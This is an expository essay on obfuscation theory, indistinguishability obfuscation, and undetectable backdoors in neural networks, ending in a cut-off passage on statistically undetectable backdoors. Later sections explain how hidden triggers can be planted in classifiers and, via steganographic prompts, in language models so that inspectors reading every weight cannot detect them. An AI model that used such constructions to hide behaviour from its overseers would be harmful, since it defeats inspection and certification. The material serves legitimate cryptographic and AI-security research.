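The argument resembles the 2001 proof. Suppose someone can obfuscate the puzzle programs. Take a pseudorandom function and list its outputs, making the list longer than the function's scrambled text. Let the puzzle be to find a short program that produces this list, and let $z$ be the obfuscated puzzle program. The scrambled function is itself a solution, so a reader who holds it can use it to get the bit from $z$. To a black-box user, the list looks like coin tosses. If it really were a list of coin tosses, almost certainly no short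 program would produce it, so the puzzle would have no solution and the bit would stay hidden. Because she can't tell the two kinds of list apart, the bit stays hidden from her here too.

Neither result relies on one-way functions or any other unproven assumption. Point functions, such as password checks, are a partial exception to these limits. Goldwasser and Kalai show that if these functions can be obfuscated at all, the same obfuscator works when the reader has unrelated extra information.

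Together, these results make it hard to dismiss the theorem as applying only to contrived programs. They also use a definition that favours the reader of the code by allowing her to know more. They still show only that nobody can hide *everything* about every program in these classes.

### What an inspector cannot conclude

It is a misreading of the paper to say that it proves obfuscation impossible, and that a sufficiently competent inspector with the complete code can therefore always find out what it does. The paper had already caused "some confusion" when Barak wrote an essay explaining what its results do and do not mean. In *crypto question*, a post to a cryptography mailing list, Daw (2002) quotes another contributor's warning that the result does not necessarily apply to the programs people want to obfuscate in practice.

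Put side by side, the two claims are plainly different:

- **What Barak and colleagues proved:** there are *some* programs that no method can hide, in the sense that a reader of any scrambled version can learn something that a black-box user cannot.
- **The misreading:** for *every* program, a reader can learn whatever she needs to know.

The second claim does not follow from the first, and it is false if one-way functions exist. The program described earlier, which stretches its 128-bit input and compares the result with a stored number, is a counterexample. No efficient reader can tell whether it has a trigger, even though its author did not need to obfuscate anything.

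A program can fall under the theorem and still hide whether it has a trigger. We can use a selector bit, as before, to join that 128-bit program to an unobfuscatable one. No method can turn the combination into a virtual black box, because the definition rules out any leak and a reader can always recover the unobfuscatable part. But recovering that part doesn't help her find out whether the other part has a trigger.

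The reader in the proof also has the advantage of knowing in advance which bit selects LOCK, what TEST is for and how to use them. An inspector gets no such instructions for a program written by someone with something to hide. Even where the reader can recover the author's original text, that text may have been incomprehensible.

It is unclear how much ordinary software the theorem covers. Sanjam Garg, who works on obfuscation, told Communications of the ACM that the proof depends on a highly unusual form of code and does not limit cryptographers "in any real way". His colleague Brent Waters thought it very possible that almost all interesting programs can be VBB-obfuscated, but said that nobody knows how to characterise which ones and that a huge middle ground is unknown. Goldwasser and Kalai's results give reason to doubt that possibility, at least for cryptographic programs and readers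 with side information. Barak and colleagues also note that restricting programs to less computing power is not a promising way around the theorem, since their counterexample needs hardly more computing power than a pseudorandom function.

According to the abstract of a survey by Sebastian Schrittwieser and others, on SBA Research's *CSUR article online*, obfuscation is widely used in malware and commercial software despite the theory, and how well it withstands modern code analysis remains largely unexplored. Barak describes a cycle in which somebody builds an obfuscator, an industry adopts it, and somebody else breaks it. He attributes this to the lack of any definition of what the obfuscator is supposed to hide. This is a problem for inspectors too. Without a definition, nobody can prove that the scrambling protects its secret, and an inspector who has broken one obfuscator has no proof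 that she can break the next.

Barak and colleagues conjectured a counterpart of Rice's theorem for readers with limited time. It holds that if an efficient procedure can decide some property of a circuit's behaviour from its text, for every circuit, then an efficient procedure can also decide it with black-box access. For example, one test settles whether a circuit outputs 0 on the all-zero input. If the conjecture is true, an efficient tool that has to work on all circuits can decide no property of their behaviour from the text that an efficient tester couldn't decide without it. Barak and colleagues could neither prove nor refute the conjecture.

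They did refute a broader version, in which the tool has to be right only about circuits of some agreed kind. If the reader is promised that the circuit belongs to their unobfuscatable family, she can read off a hidden bit that no tester could find. Reading a program can therefore reveal far more than testing it when the reader knows what form the program takes. The circuits in the proof were written in a form that gives the secret away, but someone hiding a backdoor will choose a different form unless someone else dictates it.

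Such an author may not need a virtual black box either. Barak and colleagues proposed weaker guarantees that their proof does not rule out. One of these, indistinguishability obfuscation, requires only that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two equal-sized programs that compute the same function.

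## What is indistinguishability obfuscation, and does it exist?

Barak and colleagues defined indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), but nobody had a candidate that worked for all circuits until 2013. Cryptographers now have constructions that rest on well-studied assumptions. These are far too slow to use, but if the assumptions hold, an obfuscated program can hide a trigger from anyone who reads its code.

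### Comparing two texts

Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, define an indistinguishability obfuscator as an efficient randomised procedure $i\mathcal{O}$. It takes a circuit and a security parameter $\lambda$, a number that the user raises to make the result harder to break. The scrambled circuit must give the same output as the original on every input, without exception. And if two circuits $C_0$ and $C_1$ have the same size and agree on every input, then for every efficient procedure $A$ the gap

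$$\left|\Pr[A(i\mathcal{O}(C_0))=1] - \Pr[A(i\mathcal{O}(C_1))=1]\right|$$

must be negligible in $\lambda$.

The virtual black-box definition compares someone who holds the code with someone who can only run it. Under indistinguishability obfuscation, both parties hold scrambled code, and neither should be able to tell which of two equivalent programs theirs came from. The two programs must be the same size because a longer program usually has a longer scrambled version. An author can meet this condition by padding the shorter program with gates that do nothing.

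The definition guarantees nothing for two programs whose outputs differ on any input. If $C_0$ and $C_1$ disagree on one input out of $2^{128}$, an obfuscator could stamp "has a trigger" on one of them and still satisfy the definition. An inspector might hope to exploit this, since a program with a working trigger differs from a clean one on some input.

### The first circuit on the list

Anyone with unlimited time can build an indistinguishability obfuscator. Barak and colleagues noted this in their original paper, and *Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard* (2025) restates the method. Given a circuit $C$:

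1. List every circuit of the same size as $C$ in a fixed order, such as the alphabetical order of their descriptions.
2. Go down the list and compare each circuit with $C$ on every possible input.
3. Output the first one that always agrees with $C$.

The two-gate circuits "($x$ AND $x$) AND $y$" and "$x$ AND ($y$ AND $y$)" compute the same function, so the search stops at the same entry for both. The search's output depends only on the function and the size, so any two equivalent circuits of equal size produce identical texts. No reader can tell which circuit the author started from, even with unlimited computing power.

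The search is infeasible for any useful program. There are more than $10^{400}$ ways to wire 100 gates on a 128-bit input, and checking one candidate can take $2^{128}$ comparisons.

The result doesn't look scrambled, either. An inspector could pad a clean program of her own to the same size, run the same search on it, and compare the results to see immediately whether the delivered program computes the same function.

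If P equalled NP, the search for the first equivalent circuit would be efficient, because an efficient method for NP would also solve that problem. So nobody can prove iO impossible without proving that P and NP differ. But if P equalled NP, iO would be useless for hiding secrets, since one-way functions would not exist and an inspector could find any trigger efficiently. iO can hide something from an inspector only if some problem is hard for her.

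### As good as any other program

In *On Best-Possible Obfuscation*, Goldwasser and Rothblum (2007) complained that the definition of iO gives no intuitive guarantee that a circuit "hides information", and they proposed a definition that does. An obfuscator is *best-possible* if an efficient procedure can learn whatever an efficient reader learns from the scrambled version of $C_1$ by using any other circuit $C_2$ of the same size that computes the same function. The scrambled program may therefore leak information, but only information that every equivalent program of that size also leaks.

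They proved that for efficient obfuscators the two definitions are equivalent, and both directions of the argument are short.

Suppose $O$ is an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator and a reader can learn something from $O(C_1)$. Anyone who holds $C_2$ can run $O$ on it and give the reader $O(C_2)$. The reader cannot tell $O(C_2)$ from $O(C_1)$, so he must do about equally well with it. Anything he could learn from $O(C_1)$ can therefore also be learned from $C_2$.

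For the converse, suppose $O$ is best-possible and consider a reader who copies out the scrambled text. By the definition, some procedure that sees only $C_2$ produces a text that nobody can efficiently distinguish from $O(C_1)$. The definition also applies when $O$ scrambles $C_2$ instead of $C_1$, so nobody can efficiently distinguish the same text from $O(C_2)$. Hence nobody can efficiently distinguish $O(C_1)$ from $O(C_2)$.

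The equivalence means that an obfuscator can hide some secrets even when the programmer writes them directly into the code. Suppose a program PLAIN compares its input with a long random password written in its text, while a program HASHED stores only the output of a one-way function on that password. If no two inputs to the one-way function share an output, the programs behave identically. If PLAIN is padded to the size of HASHED and then obfuscated, anyone who could recover the password from the result could also recover it from HASHED, by obfuscating HASHED first. That would break the one-way function. The obfuscator therefore hides the password in PLAIN as well as the hash would have, because an equivalent program that hides it exists.

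The guarantee is only relative, though. Every working version of an unobfuscatable program gives its secret away, so iO can't protect that secret.

Goldwasser and Rothblum also showed how different the best-possible and black-box standards are. Some programs, which theorists represent as ordered decision diagrams, read their input once, from left to right, and keep very little in memory. An efficient procedure can reduce any such diagram to a standard smallest form, which is a best-possible obfuscation. Yet many natural functions with these diagrams have no black-box obfuscation if the obfuscated program must also be such a diagram. For these programs, the best-possible obfuscation is a compact diagram, which is close to what an inspector would want.

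For richer programs, they proved that an efficient obfuscator with nearly perfect secrecy would collapse the *polynomial hierarchy*, a ladder of complexity classes above NP, to its second level. Such an obfuscator would make the scrambled versions of equivalent programs so close in distribution that even a reader with unlimited time could not tell them apart. The result holds even for very simple formulas. Most theorists doubt that the hierarchy collapses, so an efficient obfuscator is unlikely to match the perfect secrecy of the exhaustive search. It almost certainly leaves differences between the scrambled versions and relies on their being hard to find.

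### The first candidate and its broken foundations

Sanjam Garg, Craig Gentry, Shai Halevi and three others published the first candidate for indistinguishability obfuscation of all circuits in 2013. It built on *multilinear maps*, also called graded encodings, which encode numbers so that anyone can add the encodings, multiply them up to a fixed number of times, and then test whether the result is zero. Nobody is supposed to learn anything else about the numbers.

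The obfuscator rewrites a formula as a long sequence of steps, each with two matrices. At each step, one bit of the input selects which matrix to use, and the product of the chosen matrices determines the answer. The obfuscator multiplies the matrices by random ones that cancel between neighbouring steps, so that a partial product looks random, and then encodes every entry. Anyone with the obfuscated program can run it by multiplying the chosen matrices in the intended order and testing the result for zero.

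This made programs much larger, even in theory. A formula with $s$ gates becomes a sequence of about $s^{3.64}$ steps, according to the review in *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026). The size of the obfuscated program at first grew as $s^{10.92}$, and later work reduced this to $s^5$. For a formula with 100 gates, $s^5$ is ten billion, before counting the size of each encoding.

Apon, Huang and colleagues built the first working version of such an obfuscator, described in *Implementing Cryptographic Program Obfuscation*. In slides for a 2014 cryptography conference, they reported obfuscating a check for a single 16-bit password on a rented 32-core machine. Obfuscation took about seven hours and produced 31 gigabytes, and each evaluation took about three hours. Trying all 65,536 passwords on that machine would take 22 years. But the security setting they used provided only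 52 bits of security, and an attack with $2^{52}$ steps takes under two months at a billion steps a second.

Multilinear maps turned out to be a poor foundation. Their encodings contain random noise, and a successful zero test reveals a small number that depends on that noise. Cryptanalysts learned to combine enough of these numbers to recover the secrets. Designers patched the maps, and cryptanalysts broke several of the patches. Jain and colleagues cite a dozen papers of this kind and describe the process as "tortuous". They write that every earlier construction needed a new hardness assumption proposed specifically to justify it. A proof from such an assumption gives little more evidence of security than the fact that nobody has found an attack yet.

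### Four older assumptions

Jain and colleagues proved that iO for all circuits exists if four problems are hard. Cryptographers had studied each for other purposes.

- *Learning with errors* (LWE). Someone picks a secret list of numbers, publishes many linear equations in them, and adds a small random error to each right-hand side. The assumption is that nobody can efficiently tell these right-hand sides from random numbers, although school algebra would solve the equations if the errors were absent.
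- *Learning parity with noise* (LPN), here over large fields. The equations are similar, but most right-hand sides are exactly correct and a small fraction are completely random, and again nobody can efficiently tell the whole list from random numbers.
- *Symmetric external Diffie–Hellman* (SXDH). This concerns pairs of mathematical groups in which it is easy to raise a fixed element $g$ to a secret power and hard to undo it, and which have a *pairing*, an operation that combines an element of each group. Given $g^x$ and $g^y$ from the same group, nobody can efficiently tell $g^{xy}$ from a random element.
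- *Pseudorandom generators with constant locality*. Some generator stretches $n$ random bits to $n^{1+\tau}$ pseudorandom ones, for some $\tau > 0$, although each output bit depends on only a fixed number of the input bits.

The newest of the four assumptions is this form of LPN, which dates from 2009 but grew out of work on error-correcting codes in the 1950s. LWE and SXDH date from 2005, and the local generators from 2000. Regev's LWE is the only one of the four with a proof that it is hard on average if a problem about finding short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, is hard in the worst case.

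This route needs no multilinear map largely because it uses a pairing, which lets someone multiply two hidden numbers, but only once. The 2013 candidate needed long chains of multiplications. Earlier researchers had reduced the problem to a single missing component, a pseudorandom generator whose output involves only one multiplication between secret numbers, but the local generators need several.

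Jain and colleagues used LPN to fill the gap. They hide the generator's seed $\sigma$ by publishing $\boldsymbol{b} = \boldsymbol{s}\boldsymbol{A} + \boldsymbol{e} + \boldsymbol{\sigma}$, where the matrix $\boldsymbol{A}$ is public, $\boldsymbol{s}$ is secret and the error $\boldsymbol{e}$ is zero in most places. Subtracting $\boldsymbol{s}\boldsymbol{A}$ from $\boldsymbol{b}$ gives the seed with a few wrong entries, and running the generator on that gives mostly correct output. They compute the products of secret numbers needed for this in advance and store them in a longer secret seed, so one multiplication remains. The corrections also fit into this longer seed because few entries are wrong. This would not work with LWE, where almost every entry has an error.

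The last stage uses *functional encryption*, a scheme in which each secret key belongs to a particular circuit $C$. Decrypting an encryption of $x$ with that key gives $C(x)$ and reveals nothing else about $x$. The obfuscated program contains keys that work one input bit at a time. Decrypting the encryption of a partial input produces encryptions of that input extended by a 0 and by a 1, and the user keeps the one that matches her next bit. After the final bit, decryption gives the program's output.

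The theorem requires the four assumptions to hold in a "subexponential" form, meaning that they must resist attackers who have considerably more than polynomial time, because the security proof handles the $2^n$ possible inputs one by one. According to *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures*, Jain and Jin later removed the exponential loss this causes for pairs of programs whose equivalence has a short proof, but an inspector who compares two arbitrary circuits lacks such a proof.

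So iO exists if these four assumptions are true, which is a much firmer answer than any available before 2020. Jain and colleagues wrote that they wanted to put iO on "terra firma", and I think that description is fair if the attacker has an ordinary computer.

### Fewer assumptions, and quantum computers

Two later results needed fewer assumptions. In 2022 the same three researchers removed the need for LWE, using LPN, local generators and DLIN, an assumption related to SXDH. In 2025 Seyoon Ragavan, Neekon Vafa and Vinod Vaikuntanathan published a construction from pairings and variants of LPN. In *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop*, Suegami (2025) groups both with the 2020 result as constructions from standard assumptions.

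All three still use pairings, which a large quantum computer would break by using Shor's algorithm to find the hidden exponents. *Lattice-based Obfuscation from NTRU and Equivocal LWE* (Cini, Lai and Woo, 2025) therefore describes the constructions from well-founded assumptions as insecure against quantum adversaries. No such machine exists yet, but an inspector can keep a copy of an obfuscated program and may be able to read later what the obfuscation hides today.

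To resist quantum attacks, researchers have turned to lattice problems such as LWE, which no known quantum algorithm solves efficiently. One approach starts from *fully homomorphic encryption* (FHE), which lets anyone compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. The obfuscated program contains an encrypted description of the original. The user runs it under encryption, then decrypts the answer with a published hint, which must reveal nothing else. Cini and colleagues write that the proposals differ mainly in how they design this hint.

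Nobody has yet proved such a hint safe assuming only LWE. *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (2026) lists four lattice candidates, including one by Cini and colleagues that also relies on a new assumption, Equivocal LWE. Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) call the existence of post-quantum iO "the main pressing question" in the area, and say that all current lattice candidates rely on new, non-standard assumptions, many of them known to be broken. They ask whether, assuming LWE, constructing iO could be reduced to obfuscating only pseudorandom functions, which would give researchers a single, smaller problem to study.

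Several lattice constructions use *evasive LWE*, the assumption, roughly, that a certain kind of hint does no harm if the values it lets people compute already look random. By 2025 there were enough attacks and counterexamples that one episode of the cryptography podcast Zero Knowledge linked to four papers on them. Suegami, whose own scheme needs a version of the assumption, argues that two repairs block the recent attacks. The repairs may hold, but some repairs to multilinear maps were later broken, so I would not yet rest a claim about permanent secrecy on evasive LWE.

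### What it costs to run

Schneier on Security's *Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (2020) called the 2020 result theoretically amazing but "not even remotely close to being practical", with simple calculations taking days. That is still broadly true, although people have started to build some of the components.

The most visible effort is Machina iO, a team supported by the Ethereum Foundation, which wants obfuscated programs to hold keys on a public blockchain. Its scheme, Diamond iO, speeds up the step from functional encryption to iO. In the older method, the user must run an entire encryption algorithm inside a decryption for each bit of the input. Diamond iO replaces this with matrix multiplication. Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) estimate in the June 2026 revision of *Diamond iO* that the step becomes at least $2^{118}$ times faster.

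This improvement does not make iO usable. The estimates also put the improved step at less than $10^{-31}$ per cent of the total running time, because decryption in the underlying scheme now dominates. Even if the step took a nanosecond, the whole evaluation would last more than $10^{24}$ seconds, or about 30 quadrillion years. Suegami and colleagues begin by saying that iO "remains far from practical".

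The circuits people have actually obfuscated are much smaller. Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, a newsletter about an interview with the team, reports that obfuscating a 4-bit circuit can take over six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file. These figures are second-hand, and the newsletter does not specify the machine. If the four bits are the input, a table with sixteen rows would fully describe the function.

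The code behind such figures also left out much of the scheme. According to Suegami's slides from July 2025, the program encrypted a built-in key rather than the whole circuit and could do only linear operations on encrypted data. The slides also list a component that could not be proved secure and parameters that might be too optimistic. According to *MachinaIO*, the team's project proposal by Sora and Enrico, matching the security proof would require some parameters to grow on the order of $2^L$ for an $L$-bit input. The team plans to ignore this until it has a production-level application, arguing that smaller parameters do not automatically mean a successful attack.

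Only a small program would have to be obfuscated to protect a large one. Garg and his co-authors found a way to do this in 2013, and the Machina team follows the same approach. The user runs the large program under homomorphic encryption and produces a short proof that she ran it correctly. The small obfuscated program checks the proof and decrypts the answer only if the proof is valid. The large program then takes only as much computation as running it under homomorphic encryption.

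The small program is still too large to obfuscate. According to the project proposal, suitable proofs are over 10 kilobytes, or about 80,000 bits of input, while the June 2025 implementation accepted "only a few" bits. *Scalable Private World Computer via Root iO* (Suegami and Bottazzi, 2025) lists checking such proofs among the pieces still missing. *Machina iO*, the roadmap from the team's parent group, PSE, set a target of at least 64 input bits for the third quarter of 2026, about a thousandth of what the proof check needs.

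In theory, the relative overhead can be much smaller for large programs. Some constructions produce an obfuscated circuit twice the size of the original, plus a term that depends on the security parameter, the circuit's depth and the input length. That added term is why a 4-bit example is so large.

### A branch nobody can see

iO's slowness doesn't affect what follows from its definition. A reader of the program described earlier could see that it compares a pseudorandom generator's output with a stored number and reject it for that, but iO hides even the comparison.

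Let $G$ be a pseudorandom generator that stretches 128 bits to 256, and let CLEAN be the bank's honest loan program, padded with idle gates. For any 256-bit value $y$, define

$$\text{BRANCH}_y(x) = \begin{cases} \text{approve} & \text{if } G(x) = y\\ \text{CLEAN}(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

with just enough padding in CLEAN to make the two programs the same size. The author has two ways to choose $y$. If he tosses coins for it, call the value $r$. If he picks a secret seed $s$ and sets $y = G(s)$, then $s$ is a trigger.

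1. **With a random value, the branch is dead.** As with the earlier program, the chance that any input opens the branch is at most $2^{-128}$. Otherwise $\text{BRANCH}_r$ and CLEAN agree on every input and have the same size, so by the definition of iO no efficient reader can tell $i\mathcal{O}(\text{BRANCH}_r)$ from $i\mathcal{O}(\text{CLEAN})$.
2. **Nobody can tell a random value from a generated one.** Suppose a reader could tell $i\mathcal{O}(\text{BRANCH}_r)$ from $i\mathcal{O}(\text{BRANCH}_{G(s)})$. Then anyone handed a 256-bit string could build the branch program around it, obfuscate it, show it to this reader, and learn whether the string came from $G$ or from coin tosses. That would break the generator.
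3. **So the working branch looks like no branch.** The obfuscated program with the live trigger looks like the one with the dead branch, which looks like the clean one. Moving from one end of this chain to the other adds up two negligible gaps and the tiny chance in the first step:

$$\left|\Pr[A(i\mathcal{O}(\text{CLEAN}))=1] - \Pr[A(i\mathcal{O}(\text{BRANCH}_{G(s)}))=1]\right| \le \varepsilon_{i\mathcal{O}} + \varepsilon_{G} + 2^{-128}$$

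Here $\varepsilon_{i\mathcal{O}}$ and $\varepsilon_G$ are the best advantages that an efficient reader has against the obfuscator and the generator.

CLEAN and the live program differ on the input $s$, so the definition of iO alone does not cover that pair. The argument therefore goes through the program with the dead branch, whose obfuscation is indistinguishable from each of theirs. The second step, which relies on the generator, also requires the obfuscator to be efficient. If obfuscating took $2^{128}$ steps, a reader who could tell the programs apart would not provide an efficient test of the generator, and there would be no contradiction. If the obfuscator were the exhaustive search, it would turn the live and clean programs into two different circuits, and a reader who had the clean one could tell them apart by comparing them.

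The argument holds even if the reader has the honest program's complete source, the design of the generator, the obfuscator, and the text of the branch, as long as she does not know how the author chose $y$. Instead of approving a loan, the branch could take any other action that fits in the same number of gates, because in the dead version it never runs.

She would have trouble using the program's size as evidence of a hidden branch. A clean program needs no idle gates, but to show that the delivered one is larger than necessary, she would have to know how small an honest version could be, and she can't even tell from the obfuscated code which gates are idle. An honest author may also have a good reason to include idle gates, since security proofs for legitimate uses of iO often require padding.

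Indistinguishability is also a problem for honest authors. If an author delivers $i\mathcal{O}(\text{CLEAN})$, an inspector can't tell from the obfuscated code that it is clean. The author can convince her by handing over the source and the random choices the obfuscator made, so that she can repeat the obfuscation and check that she gets the same file. She can then review the readable source and reject any comparison she can't explain, but the author has revealed to her whatever the obfuscation was meant to hide.

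None of this hides that the program is obfuscated. A loan calculator that arrives as 50 gigabytes of matrices is easy to recognise, and a certifier who may reject whatever she cannot judge can reject it without looking for a trigger. But she will also reject harmless programs, such as Paneth's scrambled software patch. If she has to accept such programs, the three steps above apply, and reading the programs more carefully will not help.

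## Can a network be read in full and still hide a function?

A certifier who rejects whatever she can't explain would have to reject every large neural network, because nobody can explain what most of the weights in one are for, even when its author is honest.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that for some kinds of network, an author can plant a backdoor that no efficient inspector can detect, even with every weight and all the training data. Later papers extended the result to networks with many layers and to inspectors with unlimited computing time. But each theorem covers a particular kind of network and compares it with a particular definition of a clean one, and what an inspector should conclude depends heavily on both.

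### Defining an undetectable backdoor

The definition starts from an honest training procedure, Train, which takes labelled examples and returns a classifier $h$ that outputs +1 or −1, for instance to approve or refuse a loan. A backdoor consists of two more procedures. Backdoor also trains a classifier, $\tilde h$, on labelled examples, but returns a secret key with it. Activate takes an input and the key, and returns an altered input, within a fixed distance of the original, on which $\tilde h$ gives the opposite output.

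In the bank example, Train is the procedure the bank ordered. The outside company ran Backdoor instead, and it uses Activate to tell a customer which digits of the application to change.

The backdoor is undetectable if, for any data, the classifiers that Backdoor produces are computationally indistinguishable from those that Train produces. This can hold against every efficient inspector with white-box access, or only against those with black-box access.

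The bank's accuracy test is an efficient procedure, so it would tell $\tilde h$ and $h$ apart if $\tilde h$ did noticeably worse. An undetectable backdoor therefore can't noticeably reduce accuracy, and the inputs that trigger it must be extremely rare in ordinary data. It must also pass every other efficient test, including those that nobody has invented yet. Earlier researchers had called a backdoor undetectable when it evaded the detectors available at the time, and Goldwasser and colleagues wanted to end the resulting cycle of new detectors and new backdoors that evade them.

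They also define a separate property, *non-replicability*, which a backdoor has if seeing any number of altered inputs doesn't help someone without the key make a new one. The dishonest company would want this, since otherwise a customer who bought one altered application could use it to make and sell others.

### A signature check beside the classifier

The first construction works for any training procedure. The author adds a component that treats one part of the input as a message and another part as a digital signature on it. If the signature is valid, the component replaces the classifier's answer with the one specified in the message. Otherwise the classifier's answer is unchanged. The component contains only the public key, and the author keeps the secret key.

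A tester without the secret key can't produce a valid signature, so every answer she gets comes from the original classifier. The backdoor is therefore undetectable under black-box access if one-way functions exist. It is also non-replicable, because signatures on old messages don't help anyone sign a new one.

White-box access doesn't help her find a trigger either, because no efficient algorithm given the weights can find an input on which the two classifiers differ. She may well notice the signature check, though, and Goldwasser and colleagues concede that someone who has the model may be able to work out that it has a backdoor. If she does notice the check, she can ask what it is for but can't set it off, like the reader of the loan program that compared a hash of its input with a stored number.

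The researchers took a step towards hiding the check by showing that a four-layer network can verify one lattice-based kind of signature. Adding the check to a deeper network therefore leaves the depth unchanged. They thought the result would look more like a trained network, but couldn't prove that the check was undetectable to someone reading the weights.

Even the black-box version matters for certifying that a classifier is robust. An *adversarial example* is an input altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong, and ordinary networks have many. Suppose a new training procedure produced classifiers that had none. Applying the signature construction to that procedure would yield a classifier in which every input has an adversarial example that only the holder of the key can find. No amount of querying would distinguish the two classifiers. If the procedure also allowed a white-box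 undetectable backdoor, nobody could efficiently certify robustness from the weights.

### Weights that are supposed to be random

To hide a backdoor from someone reading the weights, Goldwasser and colleagues turned to networks that contain random numbers by design. Their main example is a method that Rahimi and Recht published in 2007, called *random Fourier features*. The network has one hidden layer, and training never touches that layer's weights. The algorithm draws them from a normal distribution (the bell curve) and leaves them alone, then trains only the output weights. The classifier is

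$$h(x) = \operatorname{sgn}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\right)$$

Here $x$ is a list of $d$ input numbers and $g_i$ is the list of $d$ random weights for unit $i$. The expression $\langle g_i, x\rangle$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products. Each $b_i$ is a random offset, the $w_i$ are the trained output weights, and $\operatorname{sgn}$ takes the sign of the total.

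A dishonest trainer can follow this procedure exactly, on the client's own data, and tamper only with the random numbers. The backdoor is a secret list $s$, and the tampered weights have the property that $\langle g_i, s\rangle$ is very close to a half-integer, such as $\tfrac12$ or $-3\tfrac12$, for every unit. Adding $s$ to an input then has a simple effect:

1. In every unit, the angle inside the cosine moves by almost exactly an odd number of half turns.
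2. Half a turn reverses the sign of a cosine, since $\cos(\theta + \pi) = -\cos\theta$. So every term in the sum changes sign.
3. The total changes sign too, whatever the output weights are, and the answer flips. The only condition is that the total was not too close to zero to begin with.

Because the output weights don't matter, the client can dictate how to train them, and can even insist on a method designed to resist adversarial examples.

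The weights of each unit can be treated as a point in $d$-dimensional space. In an untampered network, these points form a round cloud. In a tampered one, they lie in thin parallel sheets stacked along the direction of $s$, an arrangement cryptographers call "Gaussian pancakes". From almost any other direction, the stack looks like the same round cloud. An inspector could quickly check for the sheets if she knew $s$, but she can't find it among all the directions in a space that may have thousands of dimensions.

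In 2021 Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang proved that telling such sheets from a round cloud is as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in lattices, a problem related to learning with errors, which some iO constructions rely on. Any efficient method of detecting this backdoor would therefore also solve a lattice problem that cryptographers rely on being hard. These lattice problems are assumed to be hard even for quantum computers, which makes this a safer assumption than the pairing assumptions used to build iO.

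The fewer inputs the key changes, the smaller the lattice problem that protects it. With 10,000 inputs, for example, a key that changes 100 of them is protected by a problem in only 100 dimensions.

This backdoor is replicable, since anyone who sees an input before and after the alteration can subtract one from the other and get $s$. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report a more serious weakness, which they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. Someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples for this classifier that are stronger than those the key provides. Goldwasser and colleagues had presented the backdoor as more powerful than naturally occurring adversarial examples because it needs a much smaller change to the input. If Christ and Gunn are right, the theorem about detection still holds, but customers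 could work out for themselves what the company in the story sells.

### A second example, with ReLU units

Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a similar result for networks built from *ReLU* units, which output their total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The honest procedure again draws the hidden weights at random. It then averages the units' outputs and answers yes if the average exceeds a threshold. This threshold is the only number learned in training.

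In the tampered network, the weights vary slightly more along one secret direction than along any other. Pushing an input along that direction raises the average, so the key can turn a no into a yes, but not a yes into a no. To find the direction, an inspector would have to solve a problem called *sparse PCA*. Principal component analysis, or PCA, finds the directions in which data vary most. It is generally easy, but it becomes hard when the extra variation is faint and involves only a few coordinates.

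The evidence for this hardness comes from the *planted clique* conjecture. Suppose a coin toss decides whether to connect each pair in a large set of points, and someone then connects every pair within a small group of them. The conjecture is that no efficient procedure can detect the added connections if the group is small enough. Many people have tried and failed to refute it, but it has had less scrutiny as a basis for security than the lattice problems.

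The authors did not try to optimise this construction, which is even further from ordinary training than the first because it learns only one threshold from the data. They included it to show that the approach doesn't depend on cosines. The approach requires a training procedure that draws random numbers, and a second source of numbers that looks the same but contains a secret. The authors speculate that other kinds of network would work too.

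### Obfuscating the whole network

Random-feature models are a narrow class. Goldwasser and colleagues considered the more general approach of obfuscating the signature check, but concluded that iO's guarantee was too weak to make the check undetectable, because an obfuscated component doesn't look like anything that ordinary training produces. They raised the same objection to work by Moitra, Mossel and Sandon, who had used obfuscation in 2021 to build a model that is right on its training data, wrong on everything else, and indistinguishable from a good one.

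In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) avoid the problem by changing what counts as a clean network. They assume that an honest company trains its network by any method it likes, then obfuscates it before release to protect its trade secrets and training data. Obfuscation converts the network into a logic circuit, applies iO, and converts the result back into a network that computes approximately the same function as the original. A dishonest company does the same but adds a trigger to the circuit before applying iO.

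The proof is essentially the one given earlier for the obfuscated loan program. Adding a signature check also makes the backdoor non-replicable. The theorem covers any training method, holds even against inspectors who read every weight, and assumes only that iO and one-way functions exist.

Kalavasis and colleagues also explain that the trigger relies on a pseudorandom generator because the network's author needs a problem that is hard for typical instances drawn at random. An arbitrary satisfiability puzzle could also lock the branch, since its solution would be the trigger and the branch would be dead if it had none. But although satisfiability is NP-complete, that suggests only that no efficient method solves every puzzle, and an inspector needs only a method that works on the one in the network.

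For a classifier with numerical inputs, the trigger is in the least significant digits, where a change is hard to notice. Text has no such digits, so to extend the result to language models, Kalavasis and colleagues assume that *steganography*, hiding one message inside another, can put a trigger in an ordinary-looking prompt. A second, malicious model answers any prompt that contains the trigger.

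This argument depends on the assumption that honest companies obfuscate their networks, which is far beyond what anyone can do at present. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as "purely theoretical". Bogdanov and colleagues object that even the honest models in this comparison are contrived. An inspector could also refuse a network full of obfuscated circuitry, just as she would refuse the obfuscated loan program. If obfuscation took little computation and became customary, she would lose that option, and the theorem would apply to nearly every network she saw.

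### Hiding from an inspector with unlimited time

All the results so far assume that the inspector can't do certain long calculations. Bogdanov and colleagues proved a result in July 2026 that needs no such limit. It applies to networks that meet three conditions:

- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, like the brightness values in an image file.
- The first layer compresses $n$ inputs to a much smaller number $m$, using random weights from a normal distribution that training leaves unchanged.
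- The later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances by more than a limited factor. There can be many of them, and the trainer can train them as he likes within that limit.

The backdoor is a list $z$, with every entry +1 or −1, that the first layer maps almost to zero. If $A$ is the matrix of first-layer weights, then

$$A(x+z) = Ax + Az \approx Ax$$

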